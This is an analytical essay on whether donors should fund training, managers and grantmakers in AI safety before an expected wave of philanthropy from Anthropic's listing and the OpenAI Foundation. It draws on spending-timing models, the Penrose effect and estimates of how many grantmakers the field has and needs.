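# Building absorptive capacity in AI safety before a large funding increase

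## The expected money and the field that would have to spend it

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. AI companies and governments employ some of the people who do this work. Philanthropy funds much of the rest, and most of that money comes from a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

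Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, about half of its employees participate in a scheme to donate theirs, and the company has set aside a block of its own stock. OpenAI, its main rival, answers to a charitable foundation that owns about a quarter of the company. Some of this wealth will probably go to AI safety, but most of the Anthropic part will not be available before the middle of 2027. Until then, donors who already have cash can keep paying for research as before, or they can spend part of their money on enlarging the field so that it can use the later money well.

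### Absorptive capacity

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend in a year before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply. Development economists have long used the phrase for the amount of foreign aid a country can use productively, given its supply of engineers, civil servants, roads and ports. Beyond that amount, the country can still spend the aid, but on worse projects. Management researchers use the term differently. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal applied it to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability grows out of what the firm already knows, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving area may later fail to notice what it has missed.

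The sense of "absorptive capacity" that matters for AI safety funding is the one from foreign aid, but Cohen and Levinthal's point about timing may still apply. A field that waits for the money before it trains people may not be able to train them quickly enough.

Room for more funding, a term used by the charity evaluator GiveWell, is narrower than absorptive capacity. It is the extra money that one organisation could use now at an acceptable level of value. The acceptable level depends on the funder's bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which that funder will make a grant.

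Suppose a research group spends $3 million a year and knows two excellent candidates whom it cannot afford, at $300,000 each. Its room for more funding is $600,000, while its absorptive capacity is $3.6 million a year. If a donor gave it $10 million, it could spend the money, but on weaker researchers with nobody to supervise them. If the donor instead paid to train two research managers this year, the group might be able to use $6 million well next year. Money that raises future absorptive capacity is capacity spending, and it can go to training, mentors, managers, new organisations, grantmaking staff or advice for donors.

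Adding up every organisation's room for more funding would give the wrong figure for the field's absorptive capacity. The total would be too high where several organisations hope to hire the same few candidates, and too low because it leaves out organisations that nobody has founded yet, some of which could be spending money within a year or two.

Charities in other fields are already preparing. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026), written for the Mulago Foundation, calls the general difficulty the "absorption problem". *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes an unusually tangible case at GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. Recipients need a mobile phone to get the transfer. GiveDirectly offers phones for about $15, usually subtracting the price from the first payment,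 and this year it secured investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more of them. Without the phones, it could not have distributed extra donations. In AI safety the missing inputs are mostly people, and it is harder to say which people are needed or how to get more of them.

### From donor to staff

Donated money goes through several steps before it pays for safety research. The donor often puts it first into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives an immediate tax deduction and lets the donor choose recipients later. The United States has no annual payout requirement for these funds. An adviser may help the donor choose, as may a grantmaker, whose job is to find, investigate and recommend grants. The receiving organisation then needs a plan, someone to manage the new work, and candidates worth hiring.

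The money can stop at any of these points. A donor with no settled view leaves it in the account. A grantmaker with too many applications answers some of them after the applicants have taken other jobs. An organisation with a generous grant and an overstretched director leaves posts empty. Fixing one shortage does little good if the next is just as severe. More grantmakers will not help much if nobody can run the organisations they would like to fund, nor will more able founders if no grantmaker has time to read their plans. Most of the disagreement about capacity spending is about which of these shortages will hold up the money first. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and not "an automatic step".

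Grantmaking can be passive, which means judging the proposals that applicants send in, or active, which means deciding what is missing and recruiting people to create it. For example, staff at Coefficient Giving worked with the group Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron started new programmes to address them. Active grantmaking takes far more of a grantmaker's time than renewing a grant to an established organisation, but it can also increase the number of organisations and staff available to fund, which passive grantmaking mostly cannot. The number of grantmakers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they divide their time.

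### How much money, and when

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026), written for Fortune, describes the three channels through which part of that value may reach charity.

One source of the expected money is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares to it, or 5% of the total. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If that baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make the next addition at about $124.50 a share.

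Another source of money is the shares that employees pledge, which the company matches three for one if they joined early and one for one if they joined more recently. TechCrunch put the pledged shares at about $23 billion and the match at roughly $53 billion, at a share price of $95. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their own equity, though those pledges are not legally binding.

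| Source of money | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion at $83 a share | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Partly from mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Already making grants |

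The three Anthropic rows come to about $248 billion, but Anthropic's own figure for all its commitments is higher. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company counts roughly 20% of its shares as committed to public benefit, which would be worth around $300 billion at the listing price.

The dates follow from the lock-up, the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, until 17 May 2027, but it could end earlier, after the first-quarter results. For the founders it lasts up to 365 days and could end early after the third-quarter results. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares during the lock-up, even to charity.

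Some of the money is already available, however. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) gives a more detailed schedule. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of stock in the listing itself, $1.96 billion in total. Employees, consultants and some other insiders could sell a tenth of their locked-up shares from the first trade. Larger holders may start selling a 1.8% portion on 15 December. Employees can sell another 35% after the results for 2026, and the founders 29% at around day 180. So most of the money does arrive in mid-2027, as is often said, but a determined employee could make a large gift this winter.

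The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on 24 November, just under the listing price of $83. TechCrunch's total for the Fund, the employees and the match was $156 billion at $95 a share. At the 24 November closing price, that total would be about $135 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation is already a working charity and can make grants without waiting for a lock-up to end. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to a further $27 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake has very likely gained value since. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). At that price,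 the Foundation's stake of roughly 26% would be worth around $300 billion if later share issues have not diluted it much. Its giving has been tiny by comparison. It awarded about $41 million in 2025. Over the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion of grant commitments and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

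### From a stock of wealth to a yearly flow

These figures are all totals, but a field spends money by the year. The best-known yearly estimate comes from *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

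The estimate depends mainly on how much wealth the holders mean to give away and how fast they will pay it out. Ransohoff assumed that around 10% of the philanthropic capital would be paid out each year, which implies a pool of about $370 billion. That figure looks reasonable, if anything a little low, since the four rows of the table add up to about $415 billion and Ransohoff was writing before Anthropic announced its Fund.

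The pace of giving is much less certain. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only 1% or 1.5% a year. That rate may not be directly comparable with Ransohoff's, since people who have already pledged their shares ought to give faster than rich people in general. But the OpenAI Foundation's recent rate is similarly low. Its $1 billion in eight months is an annual rate of about 0.9% of what it held at the end of 2025, and that counts commitments, not payments. Young foundations start slowly, so this is weak evidence about 2028, but it is still a reason to treat $37 billion as what donors may intend to give rather than what charities should expect to receive in 2027.

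Nobody knows what share of the expected money will go to AI safety. When Anthropic announced its Fund, it gave as examples large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers disrupted by AI. It also said that it keeps its safety research inside the company and that the Fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out one part of AI policy work. The OpenAI Foundation lists disease research among its priorities alongside reducing the harms of AI development. The employees can choose where to give, and charities for global health and animal welfare are also seeking their donations. The US Treasury secretary said on 20 November that at least one of the founders would soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

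### The field on the receiving end

Stephen McAleese, who has published the most widely used counts of the field, estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. At that growth rate, it would have roughly 1,400 in 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks this is too low because the counts leave out some staff at AI companies and some academics whose research bears on safety. The objection is reasonable, but it matters less for donors because people at AI companies and government institutes are not paid from grants. The number of people philanthropy supports could therefore be well below 1,400 even if the field is much larger than that. By a rough count, about 50 people in the field are full-time grantmakers.

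Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, a very large sum for a funder that has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it "might grow a lot", partly to spend faster as the new wealth arrives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and other funders add smaller amounts.

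A billion dollars divided among 1,400 people is about $700,000 each, which is oddly high, especially since many of them are paid from other sources. Either the headcount is much too low, or a large part of the grants pays for things other than this year's salaries, such as computing power, multi-year commitments and organisations that are still hiring. Both may be true. In either case, the field's absorptive capacity can't be inferred from its headcount alone.

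The size of the increase depends on how fast donors give and what share goes to AI safety, and nobody knows either number. If a tenth of the new giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year at Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving plans to grant for AI in 2026. If donors instead paid out 1% of the $415 billion each year, the same tenth would be about $400 million, a large increase but one the field could prepare for through ordinary growth.

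Charity as a whole would have less trouble spending the money. One reader replied to Ransohoff that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, most of them very small, and that $50 billion a year would fund 200,000 grants of $250,000, one for every eight charities. AI safety has far fewer existing organisations to fund. Its share in the high case, $3.7 billion, would fund 14,800 grants of that size, more than ten for every person in the field by the 2026 estimate.

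## The case for spending on capacity before the money arrives

The best-known argument for giving early comes from Jeff Kaufman, who runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for signs of new pandemics. He usually gives away half of his income, and in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) explained why he was considering giving some of his savings as well. Many Anthropic employees share his general approach to charity and might soon have billions of dollars to donate. Because programmes take time to scale up, the projects he most wanted to support could then be short of capacity rather than money. He argued that donations made before the new money arrived would therefore go further, especially if they helped an organisation prepare for it.

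When Kaufman wrote this, Anthropic's rumoured valuation was $300 billion, and a prediction market's median date for its public listing was June 2027. Anthropic went public seven months before that date, at about five times the rumoured valuation.

Front-loading means giving more now and less later, because later money will probably be plentiful. Kaufman's case for it combines two claims that depend on different assumptions. He argues that money does more good when donors spread it evenly over the years, and that there is a limit to how fast organisations can grow.

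### Spreading money evenly

Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. If the donor gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 increases the charity's funding by 9% if given this year but only 1% if given next year, so Kaufman would give everything now.

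Suppose the value of a year's work rises with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling adds the same amount. With budgets in millions of dollars, the charity's work over the two years is worth ln 1 + ln 10 = 2.303 without this donor, ln 1.2 + ln 10 = 2.485 if the donor gives everything now, and ln 1.1 + ln 10.1 = 2.408 if the donor splits the gift. The gift therefore adds 0.182 if given now and 0.105 if split, compared with 0.020 if the donor waits a year. To do as much good by waiting, the donor would have to turn the $200,000 into $2 million within the year.

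A small gift adds much more value this year than next even if returns are not exactly logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, it adds ten times as much. If value instead rises with the budget to the power 0.3, as one of the models below assumes for research, it adds about five times as much.

The size of the jump matters much more, and Kaufman's tenfold jump is probably too big for AI safety as a whole. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, and that this figure had been multiplying by about 1.6 each year. If the new wealth added $3.7 billion a year, the high case from the previous section, a dollar now would be worth about 3.3 dollars later. If it added $400 million, a dollar now would be worth 1.25 dollars later, and a dollar invested in the stock market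 could grow that much in a very good year. Individual organisations vary a lot around these averages, and a small group that Anthropic employees already admire might well see its funding rise tenfold.

Being wrong about the jump would make fairly little difference, at least for this half of the argument. If the $10 million never came and others gave $1 million again, giving everything now would add 0.182, compared with 0.191 for splitting the money.

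### Why organisations can't grow as fast as their funding

In the logarithmic example, the charity goes from $1.2 million to $10 million in a single year and spends all of it sensibly. Few organisations could do that, and the economist Edith Penrose gave the standard explanation of why in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959).

Managers are useful partly because they know their firm and have worked with each other. New managers can only gain this knowledge and experience by working with existing ones, who have less time for their other work while they teach. This limits how fast the management team can soundly grow, however good the firm's opportunities are. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. Adjustment costs are the time managers spend on newcomers and the mistakes newcomers make.

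Adjustment costs rise faster than growth. If a group with four managers takes on one more, each of the four loses a few hours a week. If it takes on eight, each has two people to train and little time for the original work. Tan and Mahoney write in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* that a firm that keeps growing fast for several periods in a row will start to run its current operations badly. Firms with foresight therefore slow down after a burst of growth.

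Now suppose that Kaufman's charity can at most triple its spending each year. If it spends $1 million this year, it can use only $3 million of next year's $10 million. If it spends $1.2 million, it can use $3.6 million. The extra $200,000 lets it use $600,000 more next year, if the $10 million arrives. The table shows how much the gift adds under each assumption, using the same logarithmic measure as before.

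| When the donor gives the $200,000 | No limit on growth | Spending can at most triple |
|---|---|---|
| All this year | 0.182 | 0.365 |
| Half this year, half next year | 0.105 | 0.191 |
| All next year | 0.020 | 0 |

Under the growth limit, a gift next year is worth nothing to this charity, because it will already have more money than it can use. If others go on offering $10 million a year, the early gift helps for one more year, when the charity could use the full $10 million instead of $9 million. After that, it could use the full amount even without the early gift. In total, the early gift allows the charity to use $1.6 million of other people's money that it would otherwise have had to refuse.

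That overstates the benefit, because the other donors could keep the refused money for a year or give it to someone else. The value of the early gift depends on how much better this charity is than the donors' next choice. The gift may be very valuable if every good organisation in the field is growing as fast as it can, since the next choice may then be poor, but it is worth much less if plenty of similar organisations have room to grow.

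Spreading money evenly helps whatever the charity spends it on, but the growth argument works only if this year's $200,000 pays for something that makes next year's growth easier, such as a manager who can train others. If the charity spent the money on rented computing power, it would get $200,000 worth of extra experiments but could still use only $3 million next year.

### Evidence that growth is costly

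Most of the evidence on the Penrose effect comes from businesses. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, used official records on every private company in Sweden that had at least 20 employees in November 1996. They followed 6,433 companies that had grown between 1987 and 1996, and separated jobs the companies created themselves from jobs they gained through acquisitions. Companies that had grown through their own hiring in any of the previous three years tended to grow more slowly in the current year.

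This fits Penrose's theory, but the support is weaker than it looks. The result was statistically significant only in years when a company was growing. Across all years, the estimated effect was about as large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lockett and colleagues also thought that a shortage of trainers could not fully explain the result, since a company that has been growing has usually taken its easiest opportunities already. They cited the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that adjustment costs were large at all. The explanation matters for a charity because a group that runs out of good projects needs new ideas, and training more managers will not supply them.

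Companies that had bought other companies, on the other hand, later grew faster through their own hiring. Lockett and colleagues suggested that acquisitions bring in new knowledge and managers who already know how to work together. A research group might get some of the same benefit by hiring an entire existing team, though nobody has tested this in AI safety.

A newer study is closer to Penrose's mechanism. Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* summarises research in *Organization Science* that used a decade of data from thousands of outlets of a large American franchise chain. When the chain opened new outlets, its existing ones became less likely to follow company routines, because area managers had to divide their attention. Managers who had been through more openings coped better, although the problem never went away completely. Research groups don't have routines of that kind, so the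 size of the effect can't carry over to them, but the benefit of experience might. If it does, an organisation that practises growing in 2026 will be better at it in 2027.

### Models of when to spend

Other writers had asked how to time work on AI safety long before Anthropic existed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when an hour of work does the most to prevent a catastrophe that could end or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord's main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people working on a distant danger often work on the wrong problem or on something that others would have done anyway. But some work is worth more the sooner it is done, such as changing direction, making lasting improvements in people's skills, and increasing the number of people working. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding workers later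 cannot make up for a late start.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grew too quickly could lose its values or collapse.

Those multiples were based on human-level AI being 25 to 35 years away. At 20% annual growth, a return of a hundred to one takes about 25 years. Ten years gives about six to one, and five years about two and a half to one. A shorter horizon also weakens Ord's argument for delaying research, because researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. His general ranking may still be right, but growth has a much smaller advantage over direct research than it had in 2014.

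Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled the question mathematically in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing the risks of AGI, starting with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers. The rest grows, at first by 20% a year and later by 8.5%.

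Spending adds to a stock of research, which includes trained researchers, and to a stock of influence. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research makes that year's addition to the stock only 1.23 times as large, and for influence the figure is 1.15. Influence also fades quickly, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research and influence help little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder picks the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive.

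The next table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
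| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders at the time were spending at most 3% a year, so even the lowest figure was an increase. The best schedule's advantage over a constant 4% a year varied widely. It was 39% in the medium case with AGI by 2030 and less than 2% in the hard case with AGI by 2050.

The high spending rates fall when the model accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. When Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The inputs were rough guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each and "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth behind his estimate of 20% growth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within three weeks of publication.

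The main model omits most of what matters for capacity spending. It holds the returns to money constant over time, although Cook and Corlouer observed that funders seemed short of people to vet projects and of projects that could grow. They noted that grantmakers could ease both shortages by starting new projects. They also tried adding funders who arrive later, but doubted that this would change the results much. Their support for early spending therefore depends little on Kaufman's argument, and they would probably have recommended it without any Anthropic windfall.

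A second model in the appendix to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is closer to the question. The funder has a growing stock of resources such as people, skills and trust, and can use it up to produce direct work that soon goes out of date. The best plan uses at most about 3% of the stock a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030, leaving the rest to grow. But the heaviest use comes after the most likely date for AGI, which one reader of the paper thought might be reason enough to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that a movement growing quickly enough gains more from waiting than it loses by being late. That is true only if the growth continues, and they assumed it starts at 40% a year.

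Michael Dickens has published two models, one older than Cook and Corlouer's and one newer, that differ mainly in whether money will still be useful once AI becomes very powerful. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), he assumed that it would, since donors could spend whatever was left on other good things. The best rate of giving was then about 3% a year in the decades around the expected date of AGI. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he assumed that his donations would no longer matter after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world, and he wanted to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity were equally likely to come in five years or in ten, he would give 15% of his money a year for five years and then 5% a year. With a median of seven years and a wider spread of possible dates, he would start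 at around 20% a year.

Dickens left investment returns out of the calculation because he expects only about 5% a year after inflation, though a commenter thought 50% to 100% was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. The possibility of such high returns is the strongest argument for waiting. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum. He thinks large donors should save most of their money for the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, but that the case for doing so is much weaker for small donors.

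Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied that a large donor should spend 30% to 50% of the current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, rather than the roughly 5% in MacAskill's draft. Manifund distributes other people's donations, so it has an interest in donors giving soon, but its main point is good. Future donors already hold AI stocks, so if a patient donor's billion dollars grows tenfold, their money does too, and the patient donor's share of total funding doesn't increase. In the earlier example, the patient donor needed to turn $200,000 into $2 million while others gave $10 million. If the same boom turned their $10 million into $100 million, the patient donor would need $20 million.

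They agree more about capacity. Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying in the podcast that spending which lets donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time will "often actually look the best". So a donor can accept most of his case for saving and still pay for capacity now.

### Whether someone else will pay

Vasco Grilo, who often writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, objected in a comment on Kaufman's post that large funders such as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can see the new money coming too. By his argument, they should already have moved their spending from years when an extra dollar does little to years when it does a lot, until an extra dollar did as much good in one year as in another. A small donor would then gain nothing by giving early, because the large funders would give a little less this year and a little more later.

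Coefficient Giving seems to be doing some of this. It plans a large increase in AI grants for 2026, partly because of the new wealth, which should already have reduced the advantage of giving early but is unlikely to have removed it completely. No funder could have planned in 2025 for Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion by the following November, and Grilo acknowledged that the funders' forecasts might have been wrong. In his illustration, a tenfold rise in giving by donors with this outlook, to $9 billion a year, would have taken 3% of Anthropic's value at $300 billion. At the listing price, it would take 0.6%.

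A large funder also needs staff to find and check the extra grants. If it is short of grantmakers, it may be unable to spend more this year even if it knows that money is worth more now. The objection is therefore strongest for established organisations that Coefficient Giving already supports, which can ask for a larger grant, and weaker for new or small ones. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, before Coefficient Giving began to fund it. Someone who knows a small organisation well today may have a similar opportunity.

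The new donors might pay for capacity themselves, but they would have to start later. They will have far more money than today's donors, and they stand to benefit most from a field that can use it. However, a donor who can first sell shares in May 2027 can pay to train managers only from then on, and those managers may be ready in 2028 or 2029. Today's donors can start the same training now. Starting now saves at most a few months if the capacity takes little time to build, but it could save a year or more if the new donors are slow to decide.

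Some of them don't need to wait, since Anthropic's founders and employees have already been able to sell part of their holdings. In the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one participant argued that early giving teaches other donors as well as the giver, because people learn mostly from what someone has tried. If Anthropic's shareholders accept that argument and give this winter, present donors will have less to do. But each shareholder would benefit from capacity that another had paid for, so each has a reason to let someone else pay.

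### Growth against work needed now

Money spent on training can't be spent on research, and experienced people who train others do less research themselves. Suppose a researcher spends half of 2027 training a newcomer, who from 2028 does work half as valuable as the researcher's. The field loses half a year of the researcher's work in 2027, recovers the equivalent by the end of 2028, and gains from then on. The training is well worth it for someone who expects the decisive period in 2032, but not for someone who expects it in 2028.

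Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar distinction. Building a strong AI safety field in China looks better if timelines are long, while detailed plans that use existing techniques look better if they are short. The paper also points out that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

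Manifund likewise thinks that ordinary donations and capacity spending are often hard to tell apart. A research grant can give a new organisation time to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and it gives funders results to learn from. This reduces the conflict between growth and present work. It also weakens the case for separate capacity programmes, since a field that funds plenty of good research is already building some capacity.

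### What to pay for early

Early money is most useful for things that take a long time to build, stay useful for years and can't be bought at short notice. Training managers is the clearest example, because a field with more of them can run more projects and train the next group. Supervised research on current problems is another, since it produces some results even if the funding increase falls short. A small pilot for a new organisation also fits, because its founders can make their first mistakes while little money is at stake. So does hiring a grantmaker, who will need time to learn to judge proposals well.

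The case for spending early is much weaker for anything a later donor could buy within weeks. Computing power for a one-off experiment may well deserve a grant, but only if the experiment itself is valuable enough. Donors can keep prize money until somebody wins it. A general rise in salaries may only move the same few people between organisations, unless it brings in people from outside the field or stops good ones from leaving.

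Front-loading donations makes sense only for organisations that the new donors will fund. One reader told Kaufman that Anthropic's listing probably wouldn't help PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. An organisation like that can't expect a tenfold rise in its income next year. Its supporters may do better to spread their donations evenly over time, or even to keep some back in case other funders move towards causes that the new donors prefer.

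The Penrose effect also limits capacity spending. The charity in the example could use an extra $200,000 this year because it has enough experienced people to spend it well. If a donor offered it $5 million for training this winter, the same few managers would have to find the trainees, teach them and keep the existing work going. A donor who wants the field ready by mid-2027 has only about six months. That is enough time to add some managers to organisations that can train them, but probably not enough for those managers to finish training and then train others.

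## The view that grantmakers are the scarcest input

The claim that grantmakers are AI safety's scarcest input comes mostly from grantmakers. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team before leaving for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he wrote that funders were "leaving good grants on the table right now". His team had regularly rejected proposals that probably deserved money, or left them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. He also thought more grantmakers would bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone competent can find and vet recipients.

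In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta applied the argument to Anthropic's listing in April 2026. They expected tens of billions of dollars in new giving and saw almost nobody ready to direct it. They wanted some of the new grantmakers to work independently of the large funders, so that the field would not depend on one organisation's judgement.

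All of them had a reason to favour this conclusion. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Hazell was moving to another funder, and Kim and Mehta were setting up a service to advise donors. They also know the work better than outsiders, so their interest is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

Muehlhauser's $30 million is the amount of money a new hire would move, not the amount of good the hire would do. He says that without the hire, the money would usually be granted a year later. On the earlier estimates, a dollar given to AI safety now may be worth between $1.25 and $3.30 given later, depending on how much new money arrives. Giving the $30 million sooner would then do as much good as an extra $7.5 million to $69 million given later, and even the low end of that range is far more than a grantmaker costs.

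### How many grantmakers the field has and might need

Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and described it as low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles raised it to between 70 and 90.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a higher count from the summer, with 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview Philanthropy, eight each at Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and ten across seven other funders. Not all of these 109 people investigate grants, so Hazell's estimate could still be right. The same funders expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, or about $16 million per staff member, though this total counts some money twice where one funder gives through another.

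If 45 people, the middle of Hazell's range, directed $1 billion a year, each would handle about $22 million. At that rate, $10 billion a year would need 450 people. Reaching that number would take 3.3 years if the profession doubled every year and 2.1 years if it tripled.

Grantmaking staff at the largest funder have never grown that fast. Hazell worked out from old staff lists that Coefficient Giving's programme staff roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between 2022 and 2025. The table shows how long the whole field would need at each of these rates. The $1.4 billion and $4.7 billion rows add the low and high estimates of new AI safety money ($400 million and $3.7 billion) to the present $1 billion.

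| Money to direct each year | Grantmakers needed | Years if numbers double yearly | Years if numbers triple yearly | Years at Coefficient Giving's 2022–2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | 63 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| $4.7 billion | 210 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 5 to 7 |
| $10 billion | 450 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 to 10 |

Ordinary hiring would almost keep up in the low case but would fall years behind in the high case. The charity 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, takes a position between the two. Its career review *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) estimates that even doubling annual giving would require dozens of new grantmakers.

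The arithmetic depends heavily on the $22 million figure, which is not fixed. A grantmaker can renew a $20 million grant to a familiar organisation in less time than it takes to judge forty applications from individuals. If each grantmaker directed $50 million, 200 of them could direct $10 billion.

Marcus Abramovitch tried a different check in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He divided the estimated 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers, which gave 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, that is only about three organisations per grantmaker, and fewer if people not paid by grants are excluded. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the better comparison was with the people who could work in AI safety if funded. Abramovitch answered that that group could include nearly everybody.

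Judging by his ratio, 50 grantmakers would probably be plenty to look after the existing field, so the case for hiring more depends on their ability to enlarge it.

### What happened when Coefficient Giving grew

The best evidence that they can comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the team, reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that it had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled over roughly the same period. A job notice from Coefficient Giving (2025) gives the same figure for 2024 and over $130 million for 2025.

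Mendel added that the team thought "the distribution of impact per dollar" had stayed about the same, which matters more than the growth itself. If the team had already been funding every good project and had used its new staff to fund weaker ones, the average value of a grant should have fallen. If the average held steady, good projects had been waiting for somebody to find them or read about them.

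However, the same people chose the grants and judged their value, and Mendel was writing to attract applicants to the team. Also, few research projects funded in 2025 could have shown their worth by November of that year, so they were mainly comparing how promising the grants had looked when the team made them.

The team was also small, with only three grant investigators at the end of this growth. If it had tripled from one, each investigator moved about $40 million in 2024 and $47 million in 2025. Over the same period, the field was growing, and Coefficient Giving had concluded that it spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. The episode is therefore decent evidence that two more investigators found plenty to do, but much weaker evidence that a fiftieth or four-hundredth would.

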